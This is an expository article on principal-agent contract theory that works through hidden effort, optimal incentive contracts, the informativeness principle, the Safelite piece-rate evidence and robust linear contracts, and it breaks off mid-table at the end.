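# Principal-agent contracts and the problem of unverifiable success

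## The principal, the agent and the costly task

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, wants a task done and another party, the agent, does it for her and bears the cost of the effort. Ross (1973), in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, counted the relationship among the oldest and commonest in social life and found elements of it in practically every contract. Holmström (2016), in his Nobel lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, gave the examples of a lawyer serving a client, a doctor treating a patient and a chief executive serving a company's board. The principal enjoys the benefit of good work, the agent supplies the effort, and she usually cannot see how much of it he supplies. (Much of the literature calls the principal "she" and the agent "he", which keeps the pronouns apart.)

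The same difficulty arises in small jobs. *Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) begins with a website owner who hires a designer through an online freelancing platform. If she pays him a flat sum, he earns the same for careless work as for careful work, and careless work is easier. She cannot pay him for care itself because she does not see it, but she can pay him according to something that care tends to produce, such as more visitors or sales. In this literature, a contract is a rule that sets in advance what the principal will pay after each possible result.

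*The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) describes a typical case in which the principal cannot observe the agent's action directly, and the action affects the outcome without completely determining it. The outcome also depends on luck. If it depended only on the action, the principal could work out from the outcome what the agent had done, and there would be little to study. Arrow called such cases "hidden action". The older name, "moral hazard", comes from the insurance trade, where a person with fire insurance has less reason to be careful with fire and, in the worst case, has a reason to start one.

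### Hidden actions, hidden types and persuasion

Hidden action is one of several ways in which one party can know more than the other. Dütting and colleagues follow the economist Bernard Salanié in sorting these situations by whether the better-informed party knows something about himself or about what he does, and by which party moves first.

In an auction, the seller does not know how much each bidder would be willing to pay. She moves first by announcing the rules, and the bidders then bid. What they keep to themselves is a fact about who they are, which economists call a hidden type. Insurance companies face the same problem, since people who expect to die young have more reason to buy life insurance. The design of rules for such situations goes by the names of screening and mechanism design. In persuasion, the informed party moves first. An attorney who knows whether her client is guilty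 arranges her arguments so that the judge will acquit. Contracts for hidden action belong to a third case, in which the uninformed party moves first and does not see what the other then does. A brand that hires a social media influencer, for example, sets the terms before he makes the post and afterwards sees how many people viewed it, but never how hard he tried. (Salanié knew of no application for the remaining combination, in which a party with a hidden action moves first.)

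The distinction affects what the payments are for. The designer of an auction wants bidders to reveal what they know, whereas the agent in a pure hidden-action problem has nothing to reveal when he signs. As Holmström pointed out, the two parties are then equally well informed. The principal knows how much the agent dislikes effort and how much it improves the odds of success, so she can forecast what he will do under any contract, even though she will never watch him do it. Her problem is the cost of making shirking unattractive.

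### The model

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) sets out the version of the model that computer scientists generally use. The agent chooses one of several actions. Action i costs him cᵢ, and at least one action costs nothing. The action leads to one of several outcomes. Outcome j follows action i with probability qᵢⱼ and is worth rⱼ to the principal. In a tutorial example from *Contract Theory* (Dütting and Talgam-Cohen, 2019), the agent markets a website to two kinds of visitor. Low effort costs him nothing, but it brings no visitors 72% of the time and both kinds only 2% of the time. High effort costs him 2 and brings both kinds 60% of the time.

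A contract is a list of payments tⱼ, one for each outcome. It includes no payment for an action, because the principal does not see actions. Both parties are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about how much they get on average. An agent who chooses action i can expect to receive

Tᵢ = Σⱼ qᵢⱼ tⱼ

and is left with Tᵢ − cᵢ after his costs. The principal expects a reward Rᵢ = Σⱼ qᵢⱼ rⱼ and keeps Rᵢ − Tᵢ. The payment drops out when one adds the two together, which leaves Rᵢ − cᵢ. So the contract divides the total between them, and it changes the size of the total only by changing which action the agent picks.

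The principal first offers a contract, which the agent accepts or refuses. If he accepts, he takes an action that she does not see. Chance then determines the outcome, the principal receives her reward, and she pays the agent what the contract prescribes for that outcome.

The contract has to satisfy two conditions if the principal wants a particular action i from the agent. The incentive constraint requires that he gain at least as much from i as from any other action k:

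Tᵢ − cᵢ ≥ Tₖ − cₖ for every k.

The participation constraint requires that the agent expect at least as much from the contract as he could get elsewhere, which the basic model sets at zero. A third restriction, limited liability, requires that no payment be negative, so the principal can deny the agent a bonus but cannot fine him. If the agent also has an action that costs him nothing, such as doing no work, the participation constraint is satisfied automatically. He cannot lose money by accepting the contract and taking that action, and he would choose a different one only if he expected to do at least as well.

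### An example with numbers

In the simplest interesting case, the agent can work or shirk, and the task can succeed or fail. Suppose success is worth 100 to the principal and failure is worth nothing.

| Action | Cost to the agent | Probability of success | Expected reward to the principal | Reward minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | 0.8 | 80 | 70 |
| Shirk | 0 | 0.3 | 30 | 30 |

Work is worth doing, since it costs 10 and adds 50 to the expected reward. But an unpaid agent will shirk, because he bears the cost while the principal gets the reward. She then expects 30. A flat wage does not help her. If she pays him 16 whatever happens, he still shirks, and she is left with an expected 14.

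Now suppose that she promises a success payment: b if the task succeeds, nothing if it fails. An agent who works expects 0.8b − 10. An agent who shirks expects 0.3b. The incentive constraint is

0.8b − 10 ≥ 0.3b, or 0.5b ≥ 10, or b ≥ 20.

The smallest success payment that induces work is therefore 20. At exactly 20 the agent is indifferent, and the usual convention is that he then does what the principal prefers. A cent more would make him strictly prefer to work. Paying him something after failure as well would not help the principal. Work raises the chance of success by 0.5 and lowers the chance of failure by the same amount, so the success payment must exceed the failure payment by at least 20. Anything she paid after failure would have to be added to the success payment too.

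The principal pays the 20 with probability 0.8, so the expected payment is 16. The agent keeps 6 after the cost of his effort. The principal keeps 80 − 16 = 64, compared with 30 from an unpaid agent who shirks and 14 when she paid the same 16 as a flat wage.

| Arrangement | What the agent does | Principal expects | Agent expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | Shirks | 30 | 0 | 30 |
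| 20 after success | Works | 64 | 6 | 70 |
| Payment for effort itself | Works | 70 | 0 | 70 |

The last row shows what economists call the first best, the result the parties would reach if their contract could depend on effort. The principal would pay 10 for work and nothing for shirking, and she would keep 70. Because the contract cannot depend on effort, she gives up another 6. This is the agent's rent, the amount he expects to earn beyond the cost of his effort and what he could get elsewhere.

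The rent is 6 because an agent who shirked under the same contract would still succeed 30% of the time and collect an average of 0.3 × 20 = 6. The principal has to leave an agent who works at least as well off as one who shirks. If shirking never succeeded, a success payment of 12.5 would be enough, the expected payment would be 10, and there would be no rent.

Dütting and Talgam-Cohen give the general formula. If work costs c and raises the probability of success from p to π, the smallest success payment that induces work is c / (π − p), and the principal keeps her expected reward minus cπ / (π − p). The payment grows as the two probabilities draw closer together, because success is then weaker evidence that the agent worked. When the rent is large enough, the principal prefers to let the agent shirk even though work would be worth more to the two of them together. For example, if shirking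 succeeded with probability 0.6 instead of 0.3, the success payment would have to rise to 50 and the expected payment to 40, leaving the principal 40. She would get 60 by paying nothing and letting the agent shirk, although work would be worth 70 to the two of them together and shirking only 60.

All of this depends on limited liability. Without it, the principal in the original example could sell the whole project to the agent for 70. He would then own the result, so he would work, expecting 80 and spending 10 on effort. He would break even on average, and she would receive the first-best 70. Dütting and colleagues describe this solution as trivial but unrealistic. The agent would have to pay 70 in advance and would lose all of it one time in five, even though the principal usually has more money. Much of the older economic literature instead rules out the sale by assuming that the agent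 dislikes risk.

### A short history

Economists began to write down such models around 1970, at first to study insurance and risk sharing. In 1973 Ross named "the principal's problem", which is to choose a fee schedule knowing which action the agent will choose in response. By Holmström's account, James Mirrlees was the first to study in general terms how to motivate an agent to work diligently, in a 1975 paper that a journal published only much later, as *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (Mirrlees, 1999). Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, extended Mirrlees's formulation to ask when a principal should use further information about what the agent did. Grossman and Hart (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, replaced an earlier shortcut, which Mirrlees had shown to be unreliable, with a safer procedure that finds the cheapest way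 to induce each action separately. The example above follows the same logic, with a payment of 16 for work and nothing for shirking, and then a comparison of 64 with 30. Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström received the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for their contributions to contract theory. In its popular account, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits Holmström's 1979 article with precise answers to basic questions about performance pay, but adds that the model left out important aspects of reality. Computer scientists had already spent years on auctions and other problems of private information when Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan (2006), in *Combinatorial agency*, turned to hidden actions and modelled a principal who must motivate a whole team. Feldman (2025), in *Combinatorial Contract Design*, traces the field of algorithmic contract design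 to that paper. The new question was how to compute a good contract efficiently, if that is possible at all, when there are many possible actions or many agents. The field has grown quickly since 2019, and the applications that Dütting and colleagues discussed in 2026 include contracts that would pay an AI system for the results of a marketing campaign rather than for the amount of text it produces.

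### What the calculation took for granted

*Combinatorial agency* (Babaioff, Feldman and colleagues, 2012), the longer version of the 2006 paper of the same name, explicitly assumes that the agents' efforts are hidden but the final outcome is visible to the principal "and to others (in particular the court)". The principal can therefore write enforceable contracts based on the outcome.

This is reasonable for some tasks, such as selling, where there is a record of whether a sale went through, but much less so for others. Arrow noticed that the doctor and the patient fit the theory almost perfectly, since the patient cannot monitor the doctor's effort and the result depends partly on chance, yet doctors' fees did not depend on the result. He attributed such gaps between theory and practice partly to the cost of verifying which terms of a contract apply in a given situation. He also observed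 that superiors judge executives, and professors judge students, by criteria that nobody could have stated in advance.

In the example, the principal pays 20 after a success and nothing after a failure, so both parties, and anyone who might have to make her pay, must know which occurred. We included the cost of the work and the odds of success in the calculation, but we assumed that everyone would learn the outcome at no cost.

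## The best contract when success is verified

Suppose everyone learns the outcome at no cost and a court will enforce any payment that depends on it. The principal in the running example still loses 6 compared with the first best, because she cannot see effort. In other settings she might lose much more, but Holmström lists three cases in which she loses nothing.

### When hidden effort costs nothing

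In the simplest case, luck plays no role, so work always succeeds and shirking always fails. The principal could then promise the agent 10 after success and nothing after failure. He would work, and she would pay exactly what the work cost him, even though she never saw him do it.

The principal also loses nothing if the agent is risk neutral and can buy or rent the project, as in the sale for 70 described earlier. In *Personnel Economics*, Lazear and Oyer (2007) give the example of taxi drivers who rent a cab for a shift and keep all the fares, but they note that such jobs are exceptions.

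In the remaining case, some outcomes prove that the agent shirked. For example, output might be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 if he shirks, and anywhere between 0.1 and 1.1 if he works. Output below 0.1 then proves that he shirked, so the principal can pay a flat wage and severely penalize any output below 0.1. An agent who shirks has a 10% chance of being penalized, but one who works has none, so the principal doesn't have to compensate him for bearing risk.

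Limited liability, which rules out the sale, also caps the penalty at the loss of the agent's wage. If the wage is 10 and a shirker loses it one time in ten, he loses only 1 on average and saves the whole cost of the effort. But output above 1 proves that the agent worked, so the principal can reward that output instead. If work costs him 10 and produces such an output one time in ten, she can pay 100 when it occurs and nothing otherwise. He then expects 10 if he works and nothing if he shirks, so she reaches the first best. Dütting and Talgam-Cohen give the general rule that if an outcome has probability ε when the agent works and never occurs when he shirks, a payment of c/ε for that outcome alone is enough, where c is the cost of work.

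This scheme does not work if the agent is risk-averse. Most people would rather have 10 for certain than a one-in-ten chance of 100, so the principal would have to pay them more to take the gamble. For the same reason, a risk-averse agent would pay less than 70 for the project in the running example.

### How pay follows the evidence

Economists describe risk aversion with a utility function u(s), which gives the agent's satisfaction from a payment s and rises more and more slowly as s grows. The principal now wants the cheapest set of payments s(x), one for each outcome x, that will make the agent accept the contract and work. Let fH(x) be the probability of outcome x when he works and fL(x) its probability when he shirks. (H and L stand for high and low effort.)

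Consider a small increase in the payment for one outcome. It costs the principal fH(x) on average, because she expects the agent to work. It raises his expected utility from working by u′(s(x))·fH(x), which makes the contract easier to accept. And it widens the gap between working and shirking by u′(s(x))·[fH(x) − fL(x)]. Let λ be the value to the principal of relaxing the participation constraint slightly, and μ the value of relaxing the incentive constraint. At the best contract, the cost of the increase equals its benefit:

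fH(x) = λ·u′(s(x))·fH(x) + μ·u′(s(x))·[fH(x) − fL(x)].

Dividing both sides by u′(s(x))·fH(x) gives Holmström's formula:

1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ[1 − fL(x)/fH(x)].

The left side rises with the payment. If μ were zero, the payment would be the same for every outcome, and the agent would bear no risk. The correction to this flat wage depends on the outcome only through the likelihood ratio fL(x)/fH(x). The agent gets less than the flat wage when the ratio is above 1, meaning the outcome is more likely if he shirks than if he works, and more when it is below 1. As the ratio moves further from 1 in either direction, the outcome is stronger evidence of what he did, and his pay differs more from the flat wage.

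A small change to the running example shows how this works. Keep the same probabilities, but suppose the agent values a payment s at √s, working lowers his utility by 2.5, and he could get a utility of 2.5 elsewhere without effort. If effort were visible, a flat wage of 25 would be enough, since √25 − 2.5 = 2.5. With hidden effort, the incentive constraint requires the utility of the success payment to exceed that of the failure payment by 5. The cheapest contract pays 36 after success and 1 after failure.

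| Outcome | fL/fH | λ + μ[1 − fL/fH], with λ = 10 and μ = 3.2 | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 | 10 + 2 = 12 | 36 |
| Failure | 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 1 |

With this utility function, 1/u′ is 2√s, so 12 corresponds to a payment of 36 and 2 to a payment of 1. The expected payment is 29, which is 4 more than the flat wage. The extra 4 only compensates the agent for the risk, so the agent does not gain from it. In the earlier version, the principal lost 6, which went to the agent as rent.

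So the principal pays as if she were testing the hypothesis that the agent worked. Holmström found this surprising, because in the model she already knows that he worked, since she designed the contract to make him do so. When the task fails, she knows he was unlucky but still has to cut his pay, because he would not have worked if he had expected leniency.

This suggests that employers will tie pay less closely to results where luck plays a larger part. Lazear and Oyer describe the evidence as decidedly mixed. One explanation, which they take from the economist Canice Prendergast, is that a manager's own knowledge is worth more in an uncertain business. The firm then has more reason to let him decide and to pay him by results, even though the risk makes such pay more expensive.

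### Rare and severe punishments

Mirrlees discovered that the formula also has a troubling consequence. Suppose that output follows the normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1, and that work raises its average from 0 to 1. Any output is possible whether the agent works or shirks, but a very low output is close to proof of shirking. Output below −3 occurs about 135 times in 100,000 if the agent shirks and about 3 times in 100,000 if he works.

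The principal can therefore pay a flat wage and punish the agent only when output falls below a cut-off. At a cut-off of 0, the punishment must reduce his utility by about 2.9 times as much as working does, and an agent who works still has a 16% chance of being punished. His expected loss from punishment is then 46% of the disutility of working. At a cut-off of −3, the punishment must be about 760 times that disutility, but an agent who works almost never suffers it, so his expected loss is only about 2.4% of the disutility of working. By lowering the cut-off further and making the punishment harsher, the principal can get as close to the first best as she likes, but she never reaches it. No contract is best, because another with a rarer and harsher punishment is always slightly better.

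Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic. It requires the principal to be able to make the agent badly off without limit. Under limited liability, she can only withhold his pay. She then has to set the cut-off high enough that a shirker runs a substantial risk of losing it, which means an agent who works will sometimes lose it too through bad luck. The scheme wouldn't work in the running example anyway, because an agent who works fails one time in five.

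### What other information is worth

If pay depends on evidence of effort, the principal should want any further evidence she can get. The *informativeness principle*, which Holmström and the economist Steven Shavell both published in 1979, states when a further signal y helps. It is valuable if and only if it carries information about the agent's action beyond what the outcome x already provides. It has no value if the joint probabilities can be written as

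f(x, y | e) = g(x | e)·h(y | x),

where e is the agent's effort. In that case y depends on effort only by way of x, and anyone who knows x learns nothing more about effort from y. The amount of noise in the signal does not decide the matter, since even a very noisy signal has some value if it passes this test.

In the original running example, where the agent is risk neutral, suppose the task leaves a log that a court could read. The log is complete 75% of the time if the agent works and 40% of the time if he shirks, whether or not the task succeeds. The probability of both success and a complete log is then 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 if he works and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 if he shirks. The principal can pay 10/(0.6 − 0.12), or about 20.8, when both occur and nothing otherwise. This lowers her expected payment from 16 to 12.5 and the agent's rent from 6 to 2.5, even though a quarter of working agents leave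 an incomplete log.

Worse information has the opposite effect. Dütting and Talgam-Cohen credit Grossman and Hart with a proof that inducing an action never becomes cheaper when random errors distort the recorded outcome. If one in ten results in the running example were recorded wrongly, the record would show a success 74% of the time after work and 34% of the time after shirking. The payment for success would rise from 20 to 25, and the expected payment from 16 to 18.5.

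Holmström illustrates the principle with insurance against burglary. The customer can take precautions that make a break-in less likely but don't affect how much a burglar takes. Suppose that precautions lower the chance of a break-in from 10% to 5%, and that the loss is then 1,000 or 5,000 with equal probability. A loss of 1,000 is twice as likely without precautions as with them (5% against 2.5%), and so is a loss of 5,000, so the size of the loss is no evidence of carelessness. The best policy makes the customer pay a fixed deductible after any break-in and covers the rest of the loss. If he also had to bear a share of the loss, he would carry more risk but have no more reason to lock the door. The conclusion would change if his precautions also limited the damage, for instance by keeping his valuables in a safe.

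A signal can also be useful because it gives information about luck. The results of other people in the same trade may show whether conditions were good or bad, which makes the agent's own result easier to interpret. For this reason, some critics of executive pay want companies to stop rewarding chief executives for gains shared by their whole industry. Lazear and Oyer found surprisingly little evidence that companies filter industry-wide shocks out of pay. Holmström agrees with the critics in many cases but warns that comparisons can discourage colleagues from cooperating, and that an oil executive whose pay ignored the oil price might invest badly.

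### Finding the best contract

The likelihood-ratio formula compares work with a single alternative. An agent with many possible actions might be tempted by any of them, and the principal does not know in advance which ones will matter. Grossman and Hart's procedure handles this by considering one action at a time. In Dütting and colleagues' version, for a risk-neutral agent with limited liability, each step is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. In the notation of the basic model, the procedure is as follows.

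1. Choose an action i. Find the payments tⱼ ≥ 0 with the smallest expected total Σⱼ qᵢⱼtⱼ such that Σⱼ qᵢⱼtⱼ − cᵢ ≥ Σⱼ qₖⱼtⱼ − cₖ for every other action k.
2. If no payments satisfy these conditions, discard the action.
3. Otherwise, subtract the smallest expected payment from the expected reward Rᵢ.
4. Repeat for every action, and choose the one that leaves the principal the most.

An action fails at the second step exactly when the agent could choose randomly among other actions, produce each outcome with the same probability as the original action does, and spend less effort on average. No payment based on outcomes could then persuade him to choose the original action.

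Dütting and colleagues use an example with three actions and three outcomes.

| Action | Cost | Chance of reward 0 | Chance of reward 1 | Chance of reward 7 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate effort | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 |
| Hard work | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 6 |

If the principal lets the agent stay idle, she pays nothing and earns 0. To get moderate effort, she must pay at least 1 on average, or the agent will stay idle. She can do this by paying 1 after either positive reward, which leaves her with 4 − 1 = 3.

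Hard work has to beat both alternatives. It beats moderate effort if

(1/6)t₂ + (5/6)t₃ − 2 ≥ (1/2)t₂ + (1/2)t₃ − 1,

which simplifies to t₃ − t₂ ≥ 3. The cheapest way to satisfy this is to pay 3 for the best outcome and nothing for the others. The expected payment is then 2.5, which also beats idleness, since it exceeds the cost of 2. The principal keeps 6 − 2.5 = 3.5, so this is the best contract. The agent has a rent of 0.5, and the first best would have been 4.

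If the principal also paid 1 for the middle outcome, the agent would choose moderate effort, because he would expect 1 from it after his costs and only 2/3 from hard work. The principal would be left with 2.

With n actions, there is always a best contract with at most n − 1 positive payments. If the agent can only work or shirk, one payment is therefore enough, and it goes to the outcome with the lowest ratio fL/fH. In the running example, that outcome is success.

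### When a better outcome earns less

The most valuable outcome is not always the best evidence of work. Suppose that in bad times a shirker produces 1 and a worker 2, and that in good times a shirker produces 5 and a worker 6. An output of 5 is worth more to the principal than 2, but it proves that the agent shirked, whereas 2 proves that he worked. If pay cannot depend on whether times are good, the principal's best contract pays more for 2 than for 5.

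*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) gives a less obvious example, with four actions and outcomes worth 1, 1.1, 4.9, 5, 5.1 and 5.2. The best contract pays roughly 0, 0, 0.15, 3.93, 2.04 and 0. The agent gets nothing for the best outcome because only the costliest action can produce it. That action costs 0.2 more than the next costliest but adds only 0.1 to the expected reward, so the principal does not want it. Yet the example satisfies the monotone likelihood ratio property, which means that better outcomes are always stronger evidence of costlier effort. With two actions, this property guarantees that pay never falls as the outcome improves, but with more than two it does not.

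Companies would be unlikely to adopt such a contract. As Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen point out, a salesperson whose pay fell after further sales would hide or cancel orders. In the example with good and bad times, an agent who had produced 5 could throw away 3 and collect the payment for 2. The contract was optimal only if he could not do this.

In 1990, the economist Robert Innes proved that the best contract under certain conditions is a debt. The agent owes the principal a fixed sum, hands over everything if he produces less than that, and keeps whatever he produces beyond it. Innes assumed that both parties are risk neutral, that neither can receive a negative share of the output, and that higher output is stronger evidence of effort. He also required that the agent's pay never fall as output rises, because the agent could then gain by destroying output. The principal's share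 can't fall either, because the agent's pay would then increase by more than output did, and he could profit by secretly adding borrowed money to the output.

Under Innes's restrictions, each additional unit of output can raise the agent's pay by anything from zero to one unit. A given payment motivates the most effort when it rewards the units that an agent who works is much more likely to produce than one who shirks, and these are the highest units. The principal therefore gives the agent all of the highest units and none of the lower ones. The best contract in the three-outcome example has this form. It pays 0, 0 and 3 for outputs of 0, 1 and 7, which is what the agent would keep if he owed the principal 4.

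### Evidence from a windshield company

The best-known test of pay for verified output comes from Safelite, an American company that replaces car windows. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996) uses the company's monthly records for 3,707 installers over 19 months. Until January 1994 they all earned an hourly wage. During 1994 and 1995 the company moved them to a piece rate averaging $20 for each piece of glass installed. It also guaranteed them about $11 an hour, even in a slow week. Safelite already had a computer system that recorded who had installed what.

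The company switched installers to piece rates in stages, so in any given month Lazear could compare those on piece rates with those still earning hourly wages. This controlled for the weather and for other changes that new managers had made. Most installers worked under both systems, so he could also compare the same person under each.

In the published version of the study, Lazear (2000) put the increase in output per worker at 44%. According to Lazear and Oyer, about half of it came from incentives, since an installer who worked under both systems raised his output by about 22%. The rest came from selection, as the new pay attracted and kept faster installers while slower ones left. An installer received roughly half the value of his own improvement as higher pay, and the company's profits also rose.

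Safelite did not choose at random who would switch first, so the comparison may not have been fair. In a later experiment by the economist Bruce Shearer, a tree-planting company in British Columbia randomly assigned planters to piece rates or hourly wages. Those on piece rates planted about 20% more, which supports the Safelite estimate of the incentive effect. Both studies show that people work harder when their pay depends on output that someone counts accurately, but neither tests the finer predictions about the shape of the best contract.

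Higher output does not always mean higher profit. Lazear and Oyer describe a footwear manufacturer that switched from piece rates to hourly wages while reorganising production. Productivity fell and profits rose, but the company changed so much else at the same time that nobody can say how much the pay system contributed. Lazear did not conclude that piece rates are better in general. Firms that pay by the hour may spend less on measuring output and get more careful work.

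Piece rates at Safelite risked careless work, because installers could earn more by hurrying. But a badly fitted windshield usually breaks soon, and the company's records identified the person who had installed it. He had to replace it in his own time and pay for the new glass before he could take on further paid jobs. Strict limited liability would not allow the company to charge him for the glass. Lazear also describes an arrangement in which the company assigned the repair at random to someone in the same shop, again without pay. The other installers knew whose mistake they were correcting, and they pressed colleagues who made too many to improve or resign.

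## Linear contracts and what the principal does not know

In theory, the best contract can be very strange. In the six-outcome example, it paid nothing for the best result. Real contracts are usually simpler. A sales agent earns a commission, a sharecropper keeps part of the harvest, and Safelite's installers earned a fixed sum for each piece of glass. These are linear contracts, which pay the agent a fixed share α of what he produces for the principal. Holmström concluded that the likelihood-ratio formula cannot explain why they are so common, since the odds of each outcome can hardly be the same in every trade that uses piece rates.

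The puzzle doesn't arise in the running example, because when success is worth 100 and failure is worth nothing, a success payment of 20 is the same as a 20% share. The two differ in the three-outcome example that Dütting and colleagues use. The best contract there pays 3 for an output of 7 and nothing otherwise, and the principal keeps 3.5. If she instead offers a share of one quarter, she gets moderate effort and keeps three quarters of 4, which is 3. To get hard work she must offer a share of one half, and she keeps half of 6, which is also 3. She therefore gives up a seventh of her profit if she insists on a plain share.

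### Bonus targets and commissions

One reason to accept the loss is that agents can game more complicated contracts. Consider a salesperson who gets a bonus if he reaches a monthly target. If he is far short of the target near the end of the month, or has already reached it, he may put off sales to get a head start on the next month. Under a commission the next sale is always worth the same to him, so he gains nothing by moving it.

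Holmström and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, modeled such an agent. In each period he sells one unit or none, and he can adjust his effort to everything that has happened so far. The principal pays him at the end, and the pay may depend on the whole record, including the order of the sales. The model assumes that effort costs him money and that he has exponential utility, so his dislike of a given gamble does not depend on how much he has already earned. Under these assumptions he faces the same problem in every period, and the principal can do no better than to pay him a base sum plus the same bonus for every sale.

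In a continuous version of the model, total output is x = e + ε, where e is the agent's effort and ε is normally distributed noise with variance σ². This is the setting in which Mirrlees found that ever rarer and harsher punishments were always better, but now the principal needs to consider only payments of the form αx + β. Let r measure the agent's risk aversion and c(e) the cost of his effort. To him, the contract is worth as much as a certain sum of

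αe + β − c(e) − ½rα²σ².

He increases his effort until the marginal cost c′(e) equals α. The principal expects (1 − α)e − β, so the two of them together have e − c(e) − ½rα²σ². A slightly larger share raises effort at the rate 1/c″, and each unit of extra effort adds 1 − α to this total. It also raises the cost of risk at the rate rασ². At the best share the two effects are equal, which gives

α = 1/(1 + rσ²c″).

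If the cost of effort is quadratic, c(e) = ke²/2, then c″ = k. With k = 1 and rσ² = 1, the agent should get half of the output. His share should be smaller if he is more risk-averse, if output is noisier, or if he responds less to incentives.

Holmström and Milgrom thought linear contracts were popular because they are robust, but admitted that their model did not show this as well as they would have liked. The principal in their model still knows exactly what the agent can do and needs r, σ² and k to set the share. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, adds that their result comes less from the agent's many opportunities for gaming than from the assumption that he faces the same problem at every moment.

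### A guarantee against unknown actions

The principal in Carroll's model knows much less. She knows some of the agent's actions, including their costs and the odds of each outcome, but he may have others she has never thought of, and she cannot say how likely that is. She therefore judges a contract by the lowest expected payoff it could give her, whatever the unknown actions turn out to be. Both parties are risk neutral, and limited liability applies.

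Suppose that she offers a share α. Let V be the most that the agent can expect, after his costs, from the actions she knows about. Then:

1. The agent expects at least V from whatever he actually does, because he would take an unknown action only if it were at least as good for him as the known ones.
2. His expected payment is also at least V, because his costs cannot be negative.
3. The principal keeps 1 − α for every α that he receives, so her expected profit is (1 − α)/α times his expected payment.

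She can therefore count on at least (1 − α)/α × V. If she knows of a single action, with expected reward R and cost c, then V = αR − c and her guarantee is

(1 − α)/α × (αR − c) = R + c − αR − c/α.

The sum of αR and c/α is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at α = √(c/R). The guarantee is then R + c − 2√(Rc), or (√R − √c)².

In the running example, work has R = 80 and c = 10. The best share is √(10/80), or about 0.35, and it guarantees the principal about 33.4. Knowing that the agent can also shirk does not raise this guarantee. The worst case is a free shortcut that succeeds just over 51.7% of the time. The agent takes it because it pays him slightly more than the 18.3 he would get from working, and the principal is left with about 33.4.

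Under the original success payment of 20, V is only 6 and the guarantee is 0.8/0.2 × 6 = 24. If there are no shortcuts after all, the larger share leaves her with 51.7 instead of 64. So she gives up about 12 in the case she expected in order to raise her minimum by about 9. Carroll warns that economists cannot use his result to justify assuming a linear contract when the principal knows every action, because the best share in that case is generally different.

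The three steps prove that a share gives some guarantee. Carroll's main theorem is that no other single contract guarantees more than the best share, and the three-outcome example shows why. Under the contract that pays 3 for an output of 7 and nothing otherwise, the agent expects 0.5 after his costs. He would therefore abandon hard work for a free shortcut that produced 7 slightly more than one time in six and otherwise nothing, which would leave the principal with about 0.67. If she instead pays 3/7 of any output, the payment for 7 is still 3, but an output of 1 now earns him 0.43. This makes the known actions more attractive to him, so a shortcut has to produce more before he will take it, and her guarantee rises to 0.95. The best share, about 0.58, raises it to 1.07.

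Carroll's proof makes the same kind of replacement for any contract. He finds the combination of output and payment that is worst for the principal among those the agent could produce. He then draws a straight line through that point that lies on or above every payment in the contract. The new contract pays the agent along this line. If the line pays something for zero output, the principal can drop that fixed sum without changing what the agent does.

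Carroll shows that a linear contract is still best if the principal knows a minimum cost for each level of average output, so the result does not depend on the possibility that the agent can produce large amounts of output for free. The result also holds if there is only one action she does not know about, as long as that action could be almost anything. It would no longer hold if she knew that any unknown action would be a small variation on a known one.

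### When the agent can do harm

The third step of the proof assumes that output cannot fall below zero. Under limited liability, the agent shares the principal's gains but not her losses. Suppose the agent has a free action, unknown to the principal, that succeeds 55% of the time and otherwise causes a loss of 200. With a share of 0.35, the agent expects 19.4 from it and only 18.3 from working, so he takes it. On average, the principal keeps 35.6 from the successes and loses 90 from the failures, so she expects to lose about 54 instead of earning at least the guaranteed 33.4.

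Carroll's remedy is to measure output from its lowest possible level. If the worst possible result is −200, the agent gets a share of output plus 200, so any damage he does reduces his own pay. In this example, he needs a share of at least 0.2 to prefer work to shirking, which means paying him 40 after an ordinary failure and 60 after a success. The expected payment for work is 56, which leaves the principal with 24, less than the 30 she could expect from an unpaid agent who shirks. The remedy also requires a known limit to the damage, which is hard to specify for some agents, including AI systems whose abilities nobody has fully explored.

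A similar problem arises if a bad action benefits the agent directly. Carroll notes that his model does not suit cases where the agent might steal all the output, because then there may be no contract that guarantees the principal anything.

### Knowing only the averages

Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen reached Carroll's conclusion under a different assumption about what the principal does not know. Their principal knows every action, its cost and its average reward, but not how likely each outcome is. They proved that a linear contract again gives her the highest worst-case profit if the lowest outcome is worth zero.

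Under a linear contract, the agent's expected pay depends only on the average reward, so the principal can predict what he will do and what she will keep. In the three-outcome example, she keeps 3 with the best share, whichever probabilities produce the average rewards. Suppose she instead pays 3 for an output of 7 and nothing otherwise. She assumes that moderate effort, which has an average reward of 4, produces 1 or 7 with equal probability. But it might produce 7 with probability 4/7 and 0 otherwise, which has the same average. The agent would then prefer moderate effort to hard work, and she would keep only about 2.3.

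### How much a plain share can cost

If the principal does know all the odds, she can work out how much she loses by using a linear contract. In the three-outcome example, the best contract earns her about 1.17 times as much as the best linear one. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen found that with n actions this ratio can get arbitrarily close to n but never exceeds it.

The upper bound of n can be shown by raising the share gradually from zero. At certain points the agent switches to a costlier and more productive action. He is indifferent between the old and new actions at each switch, so the principal receives the entire increase in surplus (reward minus cost). That increase cannot exceed her profit at that point, which cannot exceed her profit from the best share. There are at most n such steps, counting the first action, so the first best is worth at most n times what the best share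 earns her.

The ratio approaches n in an example where each step adds about 1 to the total but requires a much larger share. Each action below produces its output with certainty.

| Output | Cost to the agent | Output minus cost | Smallest share that induces it | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
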